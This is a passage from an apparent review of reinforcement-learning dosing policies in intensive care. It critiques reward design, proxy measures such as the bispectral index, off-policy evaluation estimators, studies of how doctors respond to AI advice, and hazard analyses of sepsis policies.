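The paper describes the sedation reward as close to 1 within the target range, but the printed formula never rises above −0.51. This is because the range is only one point wide, and the curves are too gradual to rise and fall within it. The reward is −0.54 for a calm patient with a score of 4 and −0.86 for an unarousable one, a difference of 0.32. The same formula works as intended for blood pressure, where the range is 20 mm Hg wide and moving into it adds almost 2. Blood pressure, which propofol lowers, therefore counts about six times as much as sedation.

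The policy earns this reward only in hours when the patient's total deviation from the two ranges has fallen, so it earns nothing for a patient who stays within both. Consider a hypothetical calm patient with an SAS score of 4 and a MAP of 90. A large dose of propofol leaves the patient unarousable with a MAP of 75. If the total adds the sizes of the deviations, it falls from 5 to 2, and the reward is 1.00 − 0.86 = 0.14 before the deduction for the dose. If that deduction is small enough, the policy would earn more by making this calm patient unarousable than by leaving a stable patient alone. The policy's predicted SAS scores show no sign that it learned to do this.

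The discount factor was 0.001, so a reward one hour later counted for a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The policy was therefore trained with almost no penalty for harms that appear later, such as delirium or delayed weaning. The paper cites evidence linking sedative overdosing to slower recovery, long-term brain dysfunction and death.

### Pain relief and survival

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a sedation policy trained on a short-term goal can learn the wrong behaviour. Romero-Hernández and Camara used 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV, nearly seven times as many as any earlier sedation study they found, and noted that none of those studies had rewarded survival. They trained two policies to set hourly doses of opioids and of the sedatives propofol, benzodiazepines and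 dexmedetomidine. One policy was rewarded only for lower pain scores, while the other was also penalised if the patient died before discharge or within 30 days after it.

They then measured how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less recorded pain. But closer agreement was associated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.12) and lower mortality for the other (−0.32). The policies differed most for patients with many long-term illnesses. The pain-only policy tended to recommend more opioid and less propofol for them, and the other policy did the reverse.

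This fits the idea that a policy can relieve pain but reduce survival, but Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and warn of confounding. Comfort care is one possible source, because dying patients often receive opioids. If the data include these patients, a policy that favours opioids will match their treatment even if the drugs did not cause their deaths. The correlation for the pain-only policy is also small.

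The pain scores may be unreliable because the team filled gaps with earlier or estimated scores. A deeply sedated patient can't report pain, so the reward during deep sedation may depend on these filled-in scores.

Even the policy penalised for deaths had a reward that allowed some uncomfortable trade-offs. The penalty for a death was ten times that for maximum pain throughout the stay, so without discounting, complete relief of such pain would offset a 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. The discount factor of 0.99 per hour makes this much worse in a long stay. At the start of a ten-day stay, discounting reduces the penalty for a death at the end from 10 to about 0.9, but reduces the pain term only from 1 to about 0.38. The same relief would then offset a rise of about 42 percentage points. Real differences in pain are smaller, but a designer who meant to put survival first would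 probably not accept that trade-off.

### Delirium that nobody can test for

Delirium is a state of fluctuating confusion and poor attention. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) developed a policy for dosing dexmedetomidine, a sedative that depresses breathing less than propofol does. The policy lost a point when delirium occurred and gained one at the end of a stay without it. The team trained it on 2,531 admissions in Seoul and tested it on 274 in Salzburg.

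Nurses in Seoul checked for delirium with a bedside test that requires the patient to respond. A patient who can't be roused can't test positive, so deep sedation can hide delirium. Lee and colleagues partly avoided this by ending each record when prolonged deep sedation began. But if they counted those stays as free of delirium, the policy gained a point for an outcome that nobody could check. In Salzburg, the only available sign of delirium was treatment with certain drugs for it, so the results there also depended on what doctors had noticed and treated.

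The policy shows no tendency toward deep sedation. For patients who developed delirium, it recommended an average of 0.117 µg/kg/h, about half the 0.236 that doctors gave. Doctors gave less, 0.153, to patients who did not develop delirium. Lower doses may be better, or doctors may have given more to patients who were already becoming restless.

The two methods of estimating the policy's value disagree about whether it helps:

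| | Policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | −0.475 | 0.283 |
| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | 0.923 | −0.251 |

The importance-sampling estimates had effective sample sizes of only 3 in Seoul and 8 in Salzburg. The 95% interval for the policy in Salzburg extends to 2.667, although a stay's total reward cannot exceed 1.

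Fitted Q-evaluation gets even the doctors' own average return wrong. In Seoul, 1,721 admissions had no delirium and 810 did. If each admission scored +1 without delirium and −1 with it, the doctors' average return was 0.36 before discounting. The importance-sampling estimate of 0.283 is consistent with that, but fitted Q-evaluation gives −0.051. With an error this large on the treatment patients actually received, fitted Q-evaluation can't be trusted to rank alternative treatments.

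No patient in the study was treated under the policy, and Lee and colleagues say that it needs further evaluation with a larger effective sample. But *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, says the policy "achieved a significant reduction in delirium incidence".

They also suggest adding an intermediate reward based on RASS. This would give the algorithm earlier feedback, but good sedation scores don't guarantee less delirium. *Dexmedetomidine’s Role in Adult ICU After 20 Years of Experience* describes a trial in 201 ventilated patients with sepsis, in which dexmedetomidine improved control of sedation without reducing delirium. A trial with 23 patients did find less delirium with dexmedetomidine than with midazolam, another sedative.

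### Controllers that track a brain-wave index

In anaesthesia, a controller can adjust propofol continuously using a number calculated from the patient's brain waves. The best-known such number is the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 to 100, with lower values for deeper anaesthesia. A 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, covers six studies of learned propofol dosing and describes BIS as both the monitor of sedation and the measure of the drug's effect.

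Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a propofol controller on simulated patients. Unlike the offline policies, it could try doses and learn from the results. Every five seconds it decided whether to infuse propofol, and it was penalised by the size of the gap between the target level of unconsciousness and the true one. On 1,000 simulated patients its typical error was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for a conventional controller that the team had tuned on a single average patient.

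The true level of unconsciousness in this simulator is

$$y=\frac{x^{\gamma}}{C^{\gamma}+x^{\gamma}}$$

where $x$ is the concentration of propofol in the brain, and $C$ and $\gamma$ describe the patient's sensitivity (here $\gamma$ is not a discount factor). The controller sees $y$ with a little random noise. Surgery, pain and other drugs have no effect on it. The experiment therefore tests whether the controller can hit a target, but it can't test what happens when the index and the patient's actual state drift apart.

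The bispectral index (BIS) does not always reflect a patient's brain state. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites a report in which a muscle relaxant lowered BIS in three awake volunteers. A controller relying on BIS would cut the propofol for a patient who was paralysed but conscious. The paper itself investigates a brief rise in BIS after the same relaxant, which could lead a controller to give too much propofol. *Remifentanil Alleviates Propofol-Induced Burst Suppression without Affecting Bispectral Index in Female Patients* reports that adding the opioid remifentanil reduced burst suppression, a pattern of very deep anaesthesia in which bursts of brain activity alternate with nearly flat stretches. BIS stayed the same, so one BIS value can correspond to different brain states.

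An index of unconsciousness is a more reasonable target for anaesthesia than a calm appearance is for treating an illness, because anaesthetics are given to make patients unconscious. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) went beyond simulation and tested a learned controller on human volunteers. They listed "imperfect measures of drug effect" among the obstacles to good control and called for more rigorous clinical study.

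Some designs use a second reading. *ICU Control using RL* combines errors in BIS and blood pressure, which would discourage a dose that reaches the BIS target but lets blood pressure collapse. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) proposes coordinating several anaesthetics at once. Such work is still mostly done in simulation. All three reinforcement-learning systems in the summary table of a late-2025 review, *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, had been tested only in simulation. Clinical trials may not settle the matter if they also use BIS to define success. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) tested a conventional controller on 180 surgical patients in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, and the primary outcome was a score for how accurately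 it controlled BIS.

### A controller rewarded for fewer seizures

A sedative could, hypothetically, stop a patient's convulsions without ending the seizure. A seizure is abnormal electrical activity in the brain, and convulsions are its visible result. A muscle relaxant can stop every convulsion without treating the seizure. Because the electrical activity can continue after the convulsions stop, doctors use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain waves, to look for seizures in patients who don't wake up.

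Sedatives are harder to judge, because propofol and midazolam do suppress seizures, and doctors use them when other drugs have failed. Suppose a controller can choose among three treatments for a patient, with these results over 24 hours:

| Treatment | Visible seizures | Seizures on EEG | Hours unarousable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiseizure drug | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Very deep sedation | 0 | 0 | 24 |

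If the controller loses one point per visible seizure, deep and very deep sedation both score 0 and the antiseizure drug scores −2. The controller may therefore choose deep sedation, which leaves the most seizures on EEG. Counting EEG seizures instead prevents that choice, but the controller then chooses very deep sedation, which still keeps the patient unconscious all day.

The designers could also subtract $p$ points for each hour the patient can't be roused. The antiseizure drug then scores $-4-2p$ and very deep sedation scores $-24p$, so the controller prefers the drug if $p$ is above about 0.18. No formula gives the right value of $p$. Prasad and colleagues cite research linking prolonged ventilation with oversedation to delirium, drug dependence, pneumonia and higher mortality, which is a reason to make the penalty substantial. But prolonged seizures can injure the brain, so very deep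 sedation may be the right choice when other drugs have failed.

An offline policy might not learn this shortcut even from a reward based on visible seizures. Doctors reserve the deepest sedation for patients with the worst seizures, so that sedation could look ineffective in the records. The shortcut is more likely where few patients have EEG monitoring and a seizure is recorded only if somebody sees it.

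None of the sedation policies described above was rewarded for reducing seizures, so none demonstrates this behaviour. Eghbali and colleagues excluded patients with status epilepticus, a prolonged or repeated seizure, because these patients need a different approach to sedation. Yu and colleagues' 2019 paper cites one study that used reinforcement learning to control seizures, but that study used stimulation in a computational model, without sedatives or patients.

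## Which checks missed these behaviours and which caught them

A policy's estimated value almost never gave these faults away. Researchers usually found them by looking at the recommendations themselves, often after the policy had scored well:

| Behaviour | Result on the usual check | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Little treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores | A similar policy ranked above the doctors with one estimator | Looking at the doses recommended for the sickest patients |
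| Strong doses that doctors had hardly ever used | The AI Clinician scored above the doctors | Counting past uses and reading hospital notes |
| Leaving intensive care on vasopressors | The average simulated stay matched the real one | Comparing simulated discharges with real ones |
| Jumps from no vasopressor to the highest dose | 10.9, against 7.16 for the doctors | Measuring the largest change in each stay |
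| Less treatment as lactate rose | Slightly higher than the safer model | Changing lactate in patients' records |
| High oxygen for nearly everyone | Best result on oxygen saturation | Counting the steps spent on high oxygen |

An estimated value averages over all patients, so a few dangerous recommendations hardly move it. It also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

### Scores that depend on the estimator

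Gottesman and colleagues tested the scoring methods as well as the policies. They grouped data from 19,275 sepsis patients into 750 clusters, then split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and scoring it on the other 20%.

One score came from a fitted model of how patients respond. It gave the impossible estimate of no deaths and much shorter stays, yet it varied little between data splits, so consistency across splits does not show that an estimate is accurate.

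The other four scores used forms of importance sampling. The per-decision form weights each reward only by the decisions made before it, which doesn't help in sepsis because the only reward comes at the end. The doubly robust form starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. The plain versions of both forms gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

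The two remaining estimators, both weighted, disagreed about the same policies and patients. The weighted doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy above the doctors, random doses and no drugs, though the estimates overlapped. The weighted per-decision estimator showed no lead for the learned policy and ranked giving no drugs highest. Gottesman and colleagues note that the doubly robust version carries over the optimistic bias of the model it starts from, so a team that reported only this score could have announced an improvement that the other score didn't support.

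In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data from MIMIC-III and compared learned policies with deliberately crude ones. In the results below, the reward subtracts a risk between 0 and 1 at each step, based on the warning score NEWS2, and a further point if the patient dies. Scores closer to zero are better, and the doctors' actual treatment averaged −4.39.

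| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Network that copies doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

With weighted importance sampling, random doses scored better than the doctors and both cautious learning methods. Conservative Q-learning varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 1.43) that its rank means little. Giving everyone the highest dose of both drugs ranked ninth of the ten policies tested with weighted importance sampling, but second on the doubly robust measure.

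The network that copies doctors should score close to −4.39, so its score can be used to check the estimators. Weighted importance sampling gives it −4.22, which is close. The doubly robust estimator gives it −0.36, which is far too good, and also scores every other policy far too well, including the one that never treats anybody. Deep Q-learning scored best or nearly best on both measures, but its doses agreed with the doctors' far less often than the copying network's did (0.06 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). Few patients could have received the treatment it recommends, so little evidence supports its high score.

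Luo and colleagues also removed a variable from the state because it recorded the fluid given in the same window, which is part of the action. No estimator would have detected this problem, and a held-out test set doesn't reveal timing errors when the same code prepares both the training and test data.

Even a precise estimate can mislead if the reward mostly reflects how ill patients were to begin with. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined this problem in policies for clot-preventing drugs, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The reward was the patient's outcome, which depends strongly on stroke severity, so a policy could look good because it was credited with patients who had milder strokes. When the study corrected the reward using a model of outcomes that contained no treatment variables, a correlation across treatment sites fell to about zero (−0.03). The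 study's six-step checklist covers the reliability of the estimate first, then tests for confounding, then causal evidence and performance elsewhere.

### Policies that change with arbitrary choices

A policy's score doesn't measure how much the policy would change if it were built differently. When Gottesman and colleagues reclustered their patients, the new policy agreed with the original only 26% of the time, or 14% with more clusters. Random guessing among the 25 dose combinations would give 4%. Some of the disagreements may be between neighbouring doses that work equally well, but a doctor would still get different advice about the same patient.

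Neural networks don't avoid the problem. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a deep Q-learning policy on 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and then varied one design choice at a time:

- whether the state includes earlier treatment;
- whether windows last one hour or four;
- whether the reward is short-term or long-term;
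- which of two similar networks summarises the patient's history;
- which random numbers start the training.

The policy was sensitive to all of them. Leaving out earlier treatment ought to change the policy, because a sensible dose depends on what the patient has already received. But the two summary networks perform about equally well on other tasks, and the random starting numbers have no medical meaning, so a recommendation that depends on them isn't a finding about patients.

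The AI Clinician team's rule for choosing among 500 versions guards against picking one with a very uncertain score, but it doesn't show how many of the other 499 would have recommended a different dose. That number would be easy to report for each patient.

Lu and colleagues also dealt with the timing problem. When a treatment fell inside a window, they ended the window at that moment and moved later readings into the next one, so the state included the readings that prompted the treatment but not its effects. They described this step as rare in reinforcement-learning research.

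### Agreement plots and importance charts

Many teams also plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If the plot is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, the policy seems to have found the best doses. The AI Clinician's developers offered this kind of evidence.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Both plots were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the plots for all three policies were indistinguishable. To see why, suppose 15% of patients on no vasopressor die and 45% of those on a high dose do, because they are sicker. For a policy that never gives the drug, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose received equals the dose received. Mortality is therefore 15% at a gap of zero and 45% at a large gap, and the plot appears to support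 withholding the drug from everyone.

Other policies look much the same because the dose levels are quartiles, so most of them lie close to zero on an axis long enough to show the largest doses. In the AI Clinician's grid, the median dose is 0.04 µg/kg/min at level 2, 0.13 at level 3 and 0.68 at the top level. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its plot differs little from the plot for no treatment. Adjusting for severity makes such comparisons fairer, but only as far as the records capture severity.

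Importance charts rank readings by how much they influence the dose, regardless of direction. Lactate could therefore rank equally high in a model that cuts treatment as lactate rises and in one that increases it. Some methods record whether a reading raised or lowered the recommended dose for each patient, but a ranking by average size of influence discards this. The rankings also don't show whether the dose itself is reasonable.

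### Changing one reading at a time

A more informative test is to change a reading and see whether the dose goes up or down. Gottesman and colleagues suggested this in 2018, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* applied it to lactate. The test needs no patient outcomes or importance weights, so it avoids the problem of having only a few matching patients.

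Ren and Liao also added random noise to creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, and measured how much the recommended doses changed. The average change was 0.058 for MedDT, the model that reduced treatment as lactate rose, and 0.021 for HCT-RL. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, the averages were 0.10 and 0.01. They count a small change as a success because they consider creatinine non-critical. That view is debatable, since sepsis often causes kidney failure, which affects how much fluid a patient can handle. A policy that ignored the patient would also score perfectly on this test.

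The lactate test has a clearer right answer, but it checks only whether treatment changes in the right direction. HCT-RL passed perfectly although it increased treatment by only about 10%. A policy that gave everyone a tenth of the dose they needed could also pass perfectly. Such tests also detect only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

### Reading individual cases

Expert review can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but clinicians can't read thousands of records. Ji and colleagues therefore used trajectory inspection, which first searches for cases where the policy recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compare the simulated course with the patient's hospital notes. These cases included the heart-surgery patient, for whom the policy recommended aggressive treatment during a recovery without vasopressors,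 and the man with lung cancer, who survived in all five simulations but died in reality.

The notes are essential because they contain what the state leaves out, such as fluid in the lungs, a tumour or a decision to stop treatment. Looking for surprisingly good outcomes could also catch a policy that withholds drugs from dying patients, if its model predicts that they will survive.

The search picks extreme cases, so it can't show how common a fault is. Jeter and colleagues' plot of one undertreated patient could be criticised as cherry-picking for this reason. After reading the cases, Ji and colleagues went back to the whole dataset and found that more than half of simulated discharges to survival happened while the patient was on vasopressors, which is much harder to dismiss than a single patient.

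The method is less suited to detecting faults that are also present in the records. For example, if a model has learned from the records of comfort-care patients to reduce treatment, its recommendation looks neither aggressive nor unusual. The method also relies on simulated patient courses, so a policy that doesn't include a model of how patients respond would need a separate one.

### Doctors as a safeguard

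Developers often answer worries about bad recommendations by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision. The AI Clinician's developers have tested how doctors respond to such recommendations.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a screen. An AI suggestion shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, compared with doctors who saw no suggestion. Showing them what other doctors had prescribed shifted the dose by 70 mL an hour, but this effect was not statistically clear. Adding a list of the readings behind the AI suggestion made no real difference (85 mL an hour). Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

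Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the suggested dose was above the usual one and less when it was below. A policy that recommends more vasopressor than doctors normally give could therefore make their prescriptions vary more. The study measured how the suggestions influenced prescriptions but did not test whether doctors could recognise bad advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse to test whether doctors would catch unsafe AI advice. Each of 38 doctors saw four patients with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice. The research team wrote all the advice, so the results don't show how often the AI Clinician itself gives unsafe advice or whether doctors would catch it.

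Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. At those rates, they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead and stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations alongside the 29%, but the two figures aren't comparable because only the 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

On a ward where most advice is safe, many of the recommendations doctors stop would be safe too. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 42 of them at the study's rates, along with about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Staff who keep overruling good advice may start to ignore the system or stop checking it.

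The 83% figure is also probably too high for subtler errors. The unsafe advice involved extreme doses, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would intervene. The doctors also had no time pressure and made only one decision per patient. The vasopressor dose recommended for the heart-surgery patient, 0.13 µg/kg/min, was wrong for her but wouldn't look extreme on a screen.

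The nurse then challenged each doctor's decision on one unsafe case. About 5% changed their minds, including two junior doctors who accepted an unsafe recommendation. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%), but a second opinion helps only if a senior colleague is available.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed usable eye-tracking data from half of these doctors. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results don't support the idea that explanations help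 doctors catch bad advice.

### A narrower question with external validation

The best retrospective evidence for a learned policy in septic shock comes from a study that asked much less of the algorithm. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA*, considered only patients already on noradrenaline. At each hour the algorithm had one choice, whether to start vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals:

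| In the external data | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This design avoids several of the earlier problems. The rule chooses between two common courses of action, since a quarter of the California patients received vasopressin, so it can't recommend a dose that only six patients had. It also can't score well by withholding vasopressors altogether, because every patient is already on one. The external data make it unlikely that the result comes from quirks of one hospital's records. Doctors' use of vasopressin varied widely across the three external datasets, from 20% to 47%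 of patients.

The usual confounding by severity probably also biases the results against the rule. Doctors tend to save vasopressin for sicker patients, which should make a policy of giving more of it look harmful. The rule looked beneficial instead, which counts in its favour.

#### What external validation can't rule out

If doctors everywhere share a habit, the resulting bias will appear in every dataset. Decisions to limit care may be one example, since doctors are unlikely to add a second drug for a patient whose treatment they expect to stop. When that patient dies, the death counts among the cases where doctors departed from the rule.

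Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their measure, the E-value, is

$$E=r+\sqrt{r(r-1)}$$

where $r$ is the size of the apparent effect as a ratio of risks. Because death was common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$, so $r=1/0.90\approx 1.11$ and $E\approx 1.46$. A hidden factor that made departing from the rule 46% more likely, and also raised the risk of death by 46%, could explain the whole result. The same formula applied to the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. That isn't much in septic shock, and the data lacked the source of the infection and the time when doctors brought it under control. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* also warns that the E-value doesn't cover severity built into the reward.

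The team ran two further tests for hidden bias, looking for effects where none should exist. The first checked whether following the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It found no clear link, but frailty doesn't affect which kind of hour a patient dies in, so the data could be heavily confounded and still pass this test. The second, more useful test examined a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. It found no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), so the method doesn't automatically favour early vasopressin.

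Following the rule was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant survival benefit or much improvement in kidney problems. Those trials didn't test individually timed treatment, so they don't contradict this result, but such a large difference suggests some remaining confounding.

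The reward could also have encouraged vasopressin for the wrong reason. It combined mortality with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose. Adding vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets staff reduce the noradrenaline, and the original SOFA score counts noradrenaline but not vasopressin. Three of the five parts of the reward can therefore improve just because vasopressin has replaced some of the noradrenaline. The link with mortality partly guards against this, because the team measured it separately from the reward. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the team weighted every part of the reward equally or used 2-hour windows.

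In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses a separate observational study, concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any fixed time limit, though starting vasopressin early may still be reasonable for selected patients.

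### Prospective trials

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not treat any patients using their rule, and they say bedside use requires randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally. The AI Clinician's developers described a prospective evaluation of their system as ongoing in 2023. None of these accounts includes results for patients treated on a policy's advice.

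Good retrospective results don't guarantee success in a trial. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require stronger evidence. By that standard, advice about vasopressin that a doctor can decline needs less evidence than a pump that sets its own dose, but it still needs a comparison between patients whose doctors receive the advice and those whose doctors don't. Vasopressin is a good candidate for such a trial because the rule would start the drug in 87% of patients and doctors start it in 31%, so the two groups would receive clearly different treatment if doctors followed the advice.

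## What safety engineers found when they analysed sepsis policies

Before running such a trial, a team can work out how its system might harm patients and then check whether it does. A safety programme at the University of York supported such analyses of two sepsis policies: a neural network adapted from the one by Raghu and colleagues, and the AI Clinician itself. Each analysis appeared about four years after the original policy, too late to influence its design.

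### A workflow and five guidewords

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, began by charting every step of the treatment process, from screening a patient for sepsis to the nurse setting the infusion. In their workflow, a doctor chooses a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, then reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. Most advisory systems give their recommendation first, but Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how the advice changes doctors' decisions.

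They then applied a method called SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. It adapts a technique from the chemical industry, in which engineers follow each flow through a plant and ask what could go wrong with it. SHARD does the same for flows of information, using five guidewords: omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied them to the delivery of vasopressors and listed six hazards:

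| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | No vasopressor given |
| Commission | Unnecessary vasopressor given |
| Incorrect | Wrong vasopressor given |
| Incorrect | Wrong dose given |
| Incorrect | Sudden change between two consecutive doses |
| Late | Delay in giving the vasopressor |

The safety engineers left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether starting vasopressors sooner helps. They also left the analysis of fluids for later, saying it could follow the same pattern.

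For each hazard, the team worked backwards through the workflow to find possible causes. They found 19 for a sudden dose change:

| Part of the workflow | Number of causes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 6 | Kinked line, failed pump, wrong dose prepared by the nurse |
| Final decision | 3 | Doctor doesn't check the current dose, or trusts the computer too readily |
| The learned model | 5 | State lacks necessary information, reward is too coarse, training data are unsuitable |
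| Data entering the model | 5 | Another patient's readings, wrong units |

An abrupt recommendation harms a patient only if a doctor accepts it and a nurse carries it out. Analysing the whole process therefore shows how human mistakes combine with faults in the model to cause harm.

The causes inside the model are much less specific than a kinked line, since almost any learned policy might have too coarse a reward or a state that lacks something. Jia (2021) explains why the method can't go much further in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that includes this analysis. SHARD suits software made of a modest number of blocks, each with a definite job. In a neural network, thousands of simple units may pass numbers to one another, and it's hard to say what "late" or "omission" would mean for any one of them. Analysts can therefore use SHARD to work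 out what would happen if the model recommended a dangerous dose change, but not whether it will recommend one.

### Turning the hazard into a requirement

The team's main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". They added five more detailed requirements, one for each cause inside the model. The table shows how they said the first version of their network met each one, and what they changed after testing it:

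| Requirement | First version | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains enough information to control sudden changes | 47 patient features | Added the change in dose since the previous step |
| The reward reflects the desired clinical outcome | 90-day survival, SOFA and lactate | None |
| Training penalises hazardous behaviour | Standard training loss with a limit on extreme values | Added a penalty for very large dose changes |
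| The team tunes the training settings on separate data | Manual tuning on 2,149 patients | None reported |
| The patients meet recognised criteria for sepsis | Standard 2016 definition | None |

By this account, the first version met all five detailed requirements, yet it recommended jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose for 35% of test patients, while doctors made such jumps for about 3%. Jia and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that only an evaluation of the trained model could show whether it met the main requirement. The wording of their requirements helps explain the failure, because they call for "sufficient" features and "appropriate" functions, and nobody can judge whether a reward is appropriate without knowing what behaviour it will produce.

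After the changes, 8% of patients still had such a jump, and the team considered the main requirement met. The requirement set no numerical limit, so whether 8% is close to 3% is a matter of opinion. The result would have carried more weight if the team had set a limit before testing.

McDermid and Jia (2020) note in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* that standards for safety-critical systems may allow only one dangerous failure in 10 million operating hours, while machine-learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent. They add that the strict limit applies to the whole system, so other safeguards can make up for an unreliable algorithm. For a sepsis policy, the main safeguard is the doctor, but doctors in the simulation described earlier would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

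Jia and colleagues collected their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is "controlled". They developed only the part about sudden vasopressor changes and marked the parts about fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards as still to be done. It is best read as a demonstration of the method, since most of the argument for the top claim is missing.

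### Did the analysis discover the dose jumps?

The 2021 paper presents the work in a logical order (workflow, hazards, requirements, test and repair), but the team's earlier papers suggest that the steps happened in a different order.

In their 2020 paper, Jia and colleagues started from the clinical knowledge that doctors change vasopressor doses gradually. They measured the jumps in the learned policy, then added the new feature and the penalty. The paper contains no workflow chart, guidewords or table of hazards. McDermid and Jia describe the same sequence, saying that the team evaluated the policy and "discovered" that it made far more sudden changes than doctors did, which led the team to write explicit safety requirements. They add that a hazard analysis would ideally start from a model of the treatment process, but for brevity they used one hazard identified from clinical knowledge.

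The 2021 paper reports essentially the same test results and the same repair, but adds the full SHARD analysis before them. Most likely, then, clinical knowledge suggested the hazard, a test confirmed it, and the structured analysis followed. The publication dates don't prove this, because the team may have drafted parts of the analysis earlier. Jia and colleagues also stress that design, testing and hazard analysis should repeat in a loop, and they argue against leaving safety assessment until after a system is designed.

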